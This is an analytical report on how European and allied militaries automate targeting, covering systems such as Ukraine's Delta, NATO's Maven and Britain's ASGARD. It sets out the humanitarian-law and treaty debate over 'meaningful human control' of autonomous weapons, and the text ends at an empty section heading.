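# Automated targeting and human control over lethal force in European law

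## How targeting is being automated and what human control means

Automated targeting is the use of software to do some of the work of finding, choosing and striking military targets. Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades, in homing torpedoes and in ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Software now also recognises vehicles in drone video, keeps a shared record of targets, proposes which weapon should hit which target and, in some drones, steers the weapon through the last stretch of its flight. Each of these functions replaces something a soldier used to do, and most shorten the time between detection and attack.

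No single rule of European law sets out how far a state may go in automating targeting. The answer has to come from the law of armed conflict, human rights law, EU law and national constitutions, much of which is older than the technology, and from the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats have argued over for more than a decade.

### Six steps from detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists six steps in *What is the kill chain*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a Russian howitzer stands under trees behind the front and a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone flies over it.

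An analyst used to find the gun alone, by watching the drone's video. Ukraine now runs recognition software named Avengers inside Delta, its battlefield management system, which is essentially a shared digital map that collects drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. Avengers analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, and the ministry says it saves analysts up to 90% of their time. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) visited a command post for *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report, and saw coloured frames on the live footage: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart.

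The published figures don't fully show how well the software does this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* says that Avengers identifies 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a single unit. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, gave 70% as the system's accuracy, which is a different measure from the share of equipment it identifies. A commander can use that share to estimate how many howitzers the software will miss. The number that matters for civilians is the false alarm rate, meaning how often the software marks a tractor as a howitzer, and neither statement gives it.

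Fixing the target means establishing its exact coordinates and whether it is a working gun, a decoy or a wreck. Software can compare the sighting with other sources. One Ukrainian regiment told the two reporters that Delta had revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that were meaningless on their own. Tracking comes next, because gun crews move after they fire. Continuous analysis of the video keeps the target's marker in the right place on the map.

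In the "Target" step, the military chooses how to attack, whether with artillery, an attack drone or non-explosive means such as jamming. Algorithms rank the targets and help match a weapon to each. Ukraine and NATO are also developing an AI model to help plan artillery fire missions, according to *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt. At this step, an officer normally decides whether to attack.

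Then somebody engages the howitzer. An attack drone, unlike an ordinary shell, can be automated in flight. Software can hold the target in the camera's view and fly the drone into it after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Finally, the unit assesses the result from the video and decides whether to strike again. An officer showed the reporters Delta's entry for one real howitzer, which listed when a unit had first sighted it, how many times Ukrainian forces had attacked it and which units had done so. With this record, the next unit can avoid wasting ammunition on a howitzer that has already been destroyed.

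The Ukrainian ministry maintains that AI mainly shortens the steps rather than replacing any of them. That seems right for tracking but is less convincing for finding and targeting, because a ranked list determines what the officer looks at first, and the officer may never consider a gun that the software didn't mark.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Two kinds of system use this software, and the law may treat them differently. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or matches targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. Delta is one example. Others are Maven, made by the American company Palantir and used by US forces in the 2026 Iran war, and Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from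 the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters.

The same recognition model can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. If an officer sees a howitzer that the model has marked on a screen and orders a battery to fire, the model has supported the officer's decision. If the officer sends a drone to a patch of forest, programmed to hit any howitzer there, and the drone selects one, the model is part of an autonomous weapon.

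Many drones at the front fall between these cases. The pilot marks the howitzer on a screen, and software does the rest of the flying. Because a person has selected the target, this is not an autonomous weapon on the definition used here, although manufacturers and journalists often call it autonomous. Dozens of Ukrainian units already fly a drone that NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes as autonomous, but it is not clear from that word alone whether the pilot or the drone chooses what to hit.

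A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. Human Rights Watch popularised them for weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a person "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after somebody has approved the target. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With people "out of the loop", it attacks without anyone's approval, and nobody can intervene.

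These labels are a poor measure of the quality of control. They describe a person's role in the decision to fire, but leave out how much time that person has, what they can see, whether they understand how the software tends to behave and whether they can refuse without trouble from their superiors. An officer who approves eighty markers an hour, each with a thumbnail picture and a score, is in the loop. The captain of a frigate who has switched on the ship's missile defence in empty sea is only on the loop, but knows almost exactly what the guns will fire at and arguably has better control than the officer. The label also depends on the step in question, since a person can be in the loop for engagement and out of it for everything that put the howitzer on the list.

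Ukraine's stated policy shows the limits of the term "human-in-the-loop". The Ministry of Defence commits itself to this principle, under which a human takes the final decision to engage and the seriousness of a possible error limits how much autonomy a system gets. Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster, backs this commitment by giving grants only to developers who accept its rules on the ethical use of AI. But the principle does not specify what the person deciding must look at, or for how long.

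### Kill-chain compression in Europe

Ukraine has gone furthest in shortening the chain. By the ministry's account, coordinating a fire mission by hand took 15 to 20 minutes or longer, from an observer's sighting to the opening of fire. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five minutes. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presents this as a result for Delta as a whole, but it is one officer's estimate for one kind of strike. AI also does not account for all of the time saved, because sightings reached the guns through a series of radio calls before Delta, and a shared map would have removed most of those calls without any recognition software.

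Targeting has increased in volume as well as speed. Euromaidan Press reported that Delta verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months of 2025, or roughly 2,000 a day.

NATO finalised the purchase of its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, which made this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, its procurement agency. The agency lists "intelligence fusion and targeting" first among the uses, followed by planning and faster decisions. The system went to Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from Mons in Belgium. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has clearance for NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*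 (2026). The American colonel in charge said in a press release from SHAPE, the command's headquarters, that this covers "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". Staff built and deployed more than 50 applications in the system during 2025, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). None of these announcements gives a time from detection to strike.

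The United Kingdom is building a "digital targeting web", a network to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across all its forces. The Ministry of Defence announced the project in May 2025 with more than £1 billion in funding. The army's contribution, Project ASGARD, went from contracts in January 2025 to a prototype in an exercise in Estonia four months later. The ministry's July 2025 press release, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, quotes the head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, as saying "What took hours, now takes minutes", but gives no measurements to support the claim.

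According to that release, the wider web was due by 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's later *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allots £1.8 billion to the web up to the financial year 2029/30 and lists its full operating capability among the investments of 2030 to 2035. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026* that the UK Commando Force had already tested a first version in Norway, that hundreds of soldiers had used the web in an exercise in May 2026, and that an "incremental uplift" is due by the end of the year.

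On 24 August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, the store of labelled battlefield images that Ukraine uses to train its recognition software (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

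Germany started later and is concentrating on the brigade it is stationing in Lithuania. Its Uranos KI project is a reconnaissance network that gathers data from uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, so it belongs to the early steps of the chain. The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, ordered eight systems from two manufacturers to test side by side, with initial capability expected between 2026 and 2028, according to the London arms fair DSEI. The regional news site osna.fm, in *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*, puts the contracts at about €55.8 million for Airbus and €80.4 million for Helsing, a Munich company that specialises in military AI. In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved €536 million for the army's first attack drones, from Helsing and the Berlin firm Stark Defence. AFP reported that the drones should reach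 Lithuania by 2027.

In November 2026 Germany moved on to the later steps. On the 11th Helsing presented Clarity, a platform of AI agents for recognising targets and assigning weapons to them, according to hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). A week later, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported that Germany wants to develop Delta further with Ukraine and test it in its own forces. On the 22nd, Euronews' *Germany tests Kamikaze drones and AI targeting technology in Lithuania* (2026) reported on German trials of kamikaze drones and AI targeting technology in Lithuania.

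Europe as a whole is moving more slowly. In a November 2026 brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn calls adoption across European NATO countries uneven and stresses US dominance of both the industry and military use (ICDS (2026)). Still, the direction is the same wherever figures exist. Outside Ukraine, almost all of this equipment is too new to have a combat record.

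### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons. In April 2013 it published a paper on the British government's policy on fully autonomous weapons. The government had given assurances that humans would always control its weapons. Article 36 replied that these assurances meant little without a definition of control, and called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

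Article 36 later set out two premises. The first is that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude this second case, though Article 36 accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" might also work.

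States began to discuss the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva in 2014, under the Conventional Weapons Convention, a 1980 UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon. The phrase spread quickly, partly because it committed states to little. No treaty defines it. Gerald Mako compares the European versions in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). The EU's common position is that people must take the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. Germany derives the requirement from humanitarian law and regards it as already binding. France speaks of "sufficient" control and counts choices made during development and programming towards it. The United Kingdom prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American formula, but adds that such involvement must amount to meaningful human control. The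 December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the kind and timing of human involvement vary with the situation.

Some governments also define autonomous weapons as those that lack adequate human control, and this matters more than the choice of adjective. Britain states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop any, and it defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that definition, a drone that selects a howitzer as its target without human input is not fully autonomous as long as the ministry judges the human involvement appropriate. The definition given above depends only on what the weapon does and treats the adequacy of control as a separate question.

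Philosophers have tried to define the phrase more precisely. The best-known attempt, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

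Suppose a school bus stops beside the howitzer while the drone is on its way. The commander has every reason to spare the children, so tracking requires that either the software or a person watching can notice the bus and call off the strike. A drone that can only home in on the howitzer fails this test, even though a human chose the target. Tracing fails if neither the officer who approved the strike nor anyone else in the chain knew how often the software errs. On this account, having a person pull the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The account is weaker as a guide to drafting law, because it does not settle whose reasons the system should follow when those of programmers, commanders and ministers conflict. It also offers no threshold that an inspector could check.

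### The duties and the law that applies

Humanitarian law sets the standard that an attack has to meet, whoever exercises control. Most of the argument depends on three duties in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. Under Article 52, an object is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working howitzer easily meets this test, but a burnt-out one probably does not. A farmer's truck near a howitzer does not meet it unless the gun crew is using the truck. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one.

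Proportionality is the duty to refrain from attacking a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty sets no ratio of harm to advantage. An attack on a howitzer may be lawful if the gun is in a forest but unlawful if it is in a hospital car park. The judgement depends on what the commander could expect before the strike, not on its actual effects.

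Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. An attack must also stop once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Compression affects this duty most directly because verification takes time, and a crew that can fire within three minutes has to decide how much of that time to spend checking the target again.

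Four bodies of law apply to automated targeting in Europe. Humanitarian law binds every party to an armed conflict, including organised armed groups, and individuals who seriously breach it can commit war crimes. All EU members, the United Kingdom and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I, while Turkey has not and is bound by customary law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe towards people within their jurisdiction. These states include the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Turkey, but no longer Russia. EU law binds the 27 member states and the companies that sell on their market, though it leaves most of defence to national governments and its AI Act excludes military systems. A national constitution binds the authorities of its own state, including the armed forces, wherever it gives them duties. NATO itself is not a party to any of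 these, so the obligations rest on its members. A German officer who works with Maven in Mons therefore acts for a state bound by all four, while a Ukrainian officer who works with Delta acts for a state bound by all but EU law.

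## The view that existing humanitarian law is enough

On one view, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already determine how far a state may automate targeting. It holds that a commander may use any weapon that he or she can use within those rules, however much of the work the software does, and that states need neither a new treaty nor a separate legal standard of human control. Campaigners count only about a dozen states that oppose a binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, but these include the United States, Russia and Israel. Several European governments accept much of the reasoning but do not draw the same conclusion.

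### Rules for people, whatever the weapon

The rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I apply to a rifle, a cruise missile and a drone alike. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it held that the principles of humanitarian law cover all kinds of weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". No new treaty was needed to make it a crime to aim a cruise missile at a school, and supporters of this view see no reason to treat recognition software differently.

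The rules also bind people and states, not machines. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* describes distinction and proportionality as duties of the persons who use a weapon. On this reading, the legal question is whether the commander who launches a drone, knowing how it behaves, can expect the attack to be lawful, not whether the drone can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If the drone is to search a forest that civilians left a year ago, where the only large vehicles are Russian, the commander can make the necessary judgements before launch. The same commander could not make them for a suburb full of delivery vans, and launching the drone there would be unlawful under the present rules.

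Humanitarian law bans few weapons outright. A weapon is banned if a treaty prohibits it (as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers), if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Otherwise legality depends on use, so a drone that would be unlawful to use over a suburb can still be lawful to use over a forest.

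A fixed threshold of human control would conflict with this scheme, and ships' guns are the usual example. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second may first appear over the horizon 25 kilometres from a frigate, which leaves the crew about 80 seconds to respond. If six arrive together, nobody can properly approve each shot, so since around 1980 navies have used guns that can fire automatically. A rule that a person must approve every target would outlaw these guns, which hardly any government wants.

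Such a rule could also forbid weapons that spare civilians. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions, each of which scans the ground below for an armoured vehicle and fires if it detects one, without a person choosing the target. If it detects none, it is designed to destroy itself. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Germany has joined, exempts munitions of this type from its ban. One condition of the exemption is that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. The states that negotiated this strict disarmament treaty therefore treated a machine's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. There is little evidence on how often autonomy spares civilians in practice.

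Both examples are evidence against a fixed threshold, but few governments now propose one. Germany wants binding rules and also holds that the necessary level of control depends on the weapon and the situation, according to the Lieber Institute comparison of European positions. A treaty like that would not restrict the frigate. The argument is therefore much weaker against having any treaty than against a treaty with a fixed threshold.

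### Washington, Moscow and Ankara

The United States combines existing law with voluntary commitments. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". According to the outlet, the US worried that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it. The US instead offered a non-binding declaration of good practice, based on Pentagon policy, which France and Germany endorsed. At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the US again preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

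Much therefore depends on what Pentagon policy contains. Its directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a government can rewrite a directive far more easily than a treaty. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and the administration had not published one by late September, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

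Russia put its position more bluntly at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate called humanitarian law "fully applicable" and saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". At the same meeting, the US delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, with specialist subgroups, to clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that both countries weakened the proposed mandate in November, but that Russia was the one that held out to the end against the word "negotiate". Løvold advocates a treaty and relied partly on what delegates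 said in the corridors.

American and Russian conduct in September fits badly with the two countries' argument that existing law is enough. In August, the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, had praised the expert group's draft for reflecting areas of convergence. According to an account relayed by Tan, American and Russian diplomats got the group to delete two requirements on the last day of the talks: that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two delegations had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Brazil later complained that the final text failed to recognise even the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate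 or limit.

If existing law is enough, these governments should lose nothing by restating it. Their best reply is that a restatement in new words rarely keeps the same meaning, because other states and courts may read new duties into it.

Turkey stated that worry on 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It understood "must" throughout the text to reflect duties a state already had, and to bind each state only to that extent. In Turkey's reading, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. Under that reading, a weapon could still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey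 also refused to accept the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument or as creating any duty to share source code or training data.

"Existing law" also differs between allies, as the statement shows. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it promised weapon reviews only in line with its own obligations, and it did not accept that the "must" paragraphs reflect settled customary law. The United States is also outside the Protocol, although it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The existing law that is said to be enough therefore includes a treaty duty to review weapons for Germany and Britain, but not for Turkey.

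### Britain and the more reserved Europeans

The Lieber Institute notes that the Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic, Central and Eastern European members of NATO also stress operational context and existing legal mechanisms over rigid definitions of control. But these states do not fully align with the United States. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden joined France and Germany in a 2025 working paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that technology would overtake states if they waited.

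The United Kingdom's position has been closer to that of the United States. It applies its formula of "context-appropriate human involvement" to the whole life of a weapon. For the frigate's guns, most of the involvement would come in design, testing and the captain's decision to switch them on. For a drone that searches for howitzers, it might consist of limits on where and how long the drone searches. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute analysis found that both governments considered existing law and national measures adequate, and that neither had supported calls to negotiate a binding instrument. Britain had also stayed out of a September 2025 statement in which 39 states said they were ready to negotiate. It has practical reasons to stay close to the US, since British forces rely on American technology. Cole and Wilkinson report that the two countries announced a partnership on AI and autonomy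 on 22 September 2026 to help their forces work together.

Britain's diplomatic position has since shifted. In early September its delegate asked only for a new mandate that could command broad support. At the November conference Britain supported negotiations but left open whether the result would be legally binding. A government can support negotiations and still believe that existing law is sufficient, because the new instrument might only spell out that law.

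Within the UK, the British formula gets most of its content from JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024. The directive turns five ethical principles from 2022 (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability) into instructions for staff. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to a higher level for approval. For targeting software, there should therefore be a record of who is responsible for the system, what its operators need to understand and how the team tested it.

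The directive doesn't set a minimum time for approving a target or a maximum error rate, and the ministry can amend it without a vote in Parliament. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry puts its AI into service. Their request seems modest, given that the country plans, by their figures, to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

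### How a weapon review works

Without a new treaty, the main legal check before a weapon is deployed is the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Opponents of autonomous weapons also value this duty. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded the expert group that reviews are a legal obligation.

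The treaty prescribes no procedure, but the ICRC published a guide in 2006 that describes the usual steps. For a drone that searches an area for howitzers and attacks them, the reviewers first decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method. An old drone with new targeting software may well qualify. They then establish its normal or expected use, meaning which targets it will attack, in what terrain, and who will operate it. They do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

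Next the lawyers check the treaties on particular weapons. If the drone can also land beside a path and explode when a person comes near, for example, it may be an anti-personnel mine. Then they apply the general rules on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe damage to the environment. For this drone the hard question is whether it is indiscriminate, which the lawyers can't assess without figures from engineers on how often the software mistakes other things for howitzers. Finally they approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as use only outside towns and for no more than 20 minutes at a time. The conditions are effective only if they are included in the manuals, training and orders of the unit that flies the drone.

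A learning system is much harder to test. Engineers can fire a few hundred ordinary shells, measure the spread, count the duds and expect the next batch to behave in much the same way. Recognition software depends on its training images and can fail abruptly when the scene changes. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it mistakes a tractor for a howitzer less than once in 1,000 sightings, they would need about 3,000 tractor sightings without a mistake. They would need to repeat this in snow, at dusk and through a thermal camera, since good results in summer daylight are weak evidence for other conditions. Britain will face this problem if it trains targeting software on Ukrainian battlefield images and then sends it to Norway.

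When developers retrain the software, perhaps because the enemy has started to weld metal cages onto its vehicles, some of the old results no longer hold, which raises the question of whether every update needs a new review. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, both the United States and France listed the review of modified systems among the questions the expert group had not settled. This admission is awkward for the United States because its case for existing law relies heavily on national procedures of this kind.

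The other common objection is that few states are known to conduct reviews. Counts over the past decade have usually come to about twenty, while more than 170 states have joined the Protocol. Those that do seldom publish the results, and Article 36 does not oblige them to. Britain published an account of its procedure in 2016 but does not routinely release its findings on individual weapons. Governments have a good reason to hide a drone's weaknesses from an enemy, but it does not justify hiding whether a review took place or what standard the reviewers applied. Without that information, outsiders have to trust lawyers who work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

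### Jamming and an enemy without limits

The military argument for leaving the law as it is comes largely from Ukraine. A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by radio, using its video feed. Near the target, the drone drops behind trees and buildings, where the signal is weakest and the enemy's jammers are closest. Once the link fails, nobody can approve the strike. A rule requiring a person to confirm each strike at the last moment would therefore make the drone unusable in practice, which a defender short of soldiers can't easily accept.

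This argument supports less autonomy than its proponents often suggest. Software that only steers the drone to a howitzer the pilot has already marked solves much of the problem of radio jamming without making the drone an autonomous weapon. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The argument is strongest for drones that must search for mobile guns far behind the front, beyond the reach of a cable or a dependable radio link.

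Governments on NATO's eastern flank add that Russia may accept no limits. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. The same reasoning applies easily to autonomous weapons. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in the war. Singapore, which would like binding rules eventually, told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

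An enemy's conduct is a reason for a state to hesitate before signing a new treaty, but it does not loosen the rules the state has already accepted. The duties that protect civilians do not depend on the other side's compliance, and military necessity is not a general exception to them. Jamming may reduce what a commander can feasibly do to verify a target. If the remaining checks cannot distinguish a howitzer from a tractor, the commander must not launch the drone.

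## The view that some autonomous weapons should be banned and the rest regulated

France, Germany and the EU accept that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Unlike the United States, they want states to spell out its implications in a new instrument. Under their two-tier approach, the instrument would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate all the others.

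Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed a version of this to the expert group in a 2022 working paper. They wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The Geneva drafts instead base the ban on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, which is a separate question from whether a person controls it. For example, a drone that often mistakes tractors for howitzers may obey its operator perfectly and still be unlawful to use over farmland. The French and German governments still tend to explain the ban at home in terms of control.

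### How France and Germany draw the line

In 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, promised that Terminator would not march in the 14 July parade. In an opinion of April 2021, the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, developed this promise into a distinction between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it, and that can act without any assessment of the situation by the military command. A partially autonomous weapon may also identify, classify and engage targets, but only within limits of time, space and circumstance that the command has set. The committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons and accept partially autonomous ones under safeguards. It also wanted research to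 continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy who used fully autonomous weapons.

An officer might send a drone over a forest to hit any howitzer there. The French committee considers such a weapon only partially autonomous, provided the officer has fixed the area, the time and the type of target. It would be fully autonomous if, after finding no howitzers, it could decide to search the next valley or attack lorries instead. The French ban would therefore cover a weapon that few commanders would want, and most of the autonomous weapons that armies do want would be regulated as partially autonomous.

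Germany makes a similar distinction. Members of parliament from the far-right AfD asked the government how it could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO to develop technical standards for autonomous systems. In its reply of 31 March 2026, published in Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government distinguished between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and seeks an international ban on them, but wants international rules for those with autonomous functions. On this reasoning, the two policies don't conflict, because NATO's standards concern weapons that Germany would permit. However, the reply contains no test for when a weapon has passed beyond human control.

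German policy fills part of this gap by dividing control into "control in design" and "control in use". iPRAW, a research panel funded by the German foreign office, set out much the same division in 2019. Control in design covers what engineers and procurement officials decide before the weapon reaches a unit. For the howitzer drone, this includes which vehicles the software can recognise, how the team tested it, what the operator sees on the screen and whether anyone can switch the drone off in flight. Control in use covers the decisions of the commander, who chooses which forest to send the drone over and when, checks that civilians have left and calls the drone back if they return. Neither kind of control can make up for failures in the other, such as software that nobody tested in snow or a commander who sends the drone over a village.

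It is harder to establish how Germany secures control in design. The defence ministry has a 46-page concept for AI, plus annexes, which the government describes as the framework for lawful, responsible, secure and reliable testing and use. The ministry's risk management must also weigh the risks of not using AI. According to the same reply to parliament, the government influences the training of software through its contracts with manufacturers. When the members asked whether the Bundeswehr requires companies such as Helsing to disclose their source code, the government answered only that it makes contractual provision for key technologies. When they asked about drone swarms too large for a person to control in any significant way, it replied that no danger existed because the Bundeswehr always follows the law, which assumes the compliance that control in design is supposed to guarantee.

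The EU's joint statements in Geneva also support the two tiers. The EU attaches a condition on human control to its funding for defence projects. All 27 governments have to agree to a joint statement, so it can't go further than the most cautious of them will accept. The governments differ most over the legal form. Austria, Belgium and Ireland have pressed for a binding treaty as soon as possible. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France's delegate said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France was ready to work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Germany's delegate spoke of a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding.

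### The characterisation in paragraph 25

From 2024 the expert group (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that its chair called a rolling text and revised after each round of talks. The group debated it section by section in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). At that session 42 states (39 by some counts) declared in a joint statement that the text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (quoted in Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). The next version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December. The group provisionally agreed on its wording, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

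The draft covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target. The chair changed this slightly in a 2026 draft, which refers to the absence of intervention "by a human operating the system" (quoted in Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari calls the capacity to select a target the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

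This description became paragraph 25 of the final report, and delegates argued over it until the last evening. They had agreed to exclude weapons for which a person has already chosen the specific target, such as a drone whose software finishes the flight after the pilot marks a howitzer on the screen. Groups of targets were more difficult, because if a commander orders a drone to attack "the howitzers in that forest", either the commander or the drone could be said to have chosen the targets.

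According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the system determines which objects belong to it, the weapon stays within paragraph 25. The paragraph therefore covers a drone sent to look for howitzers, but not one sent against four howitzers that a reconnaissance crew has just filmed. This seems the right place for the line, because when a drone is sent to search, nobody has looked at what it will hit.

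He also recorded that the description depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rules by selling a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. A ship's gun that can fire automatically at missiles would presumably also fall under paragraph 25, although the two-tier approach would regulate it rather than ban it. The emphasis on capability is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for chosen targets. Many drones will soon be able either to search for a target themselves or to attack one that the pilot has marked, depending on the setting. One delegate argued in the final week that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged", whatever the precise moment of engagement. On that reading, the rules would cover such a drone only on flights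 when it selected its own target.

### What the December draft would have required

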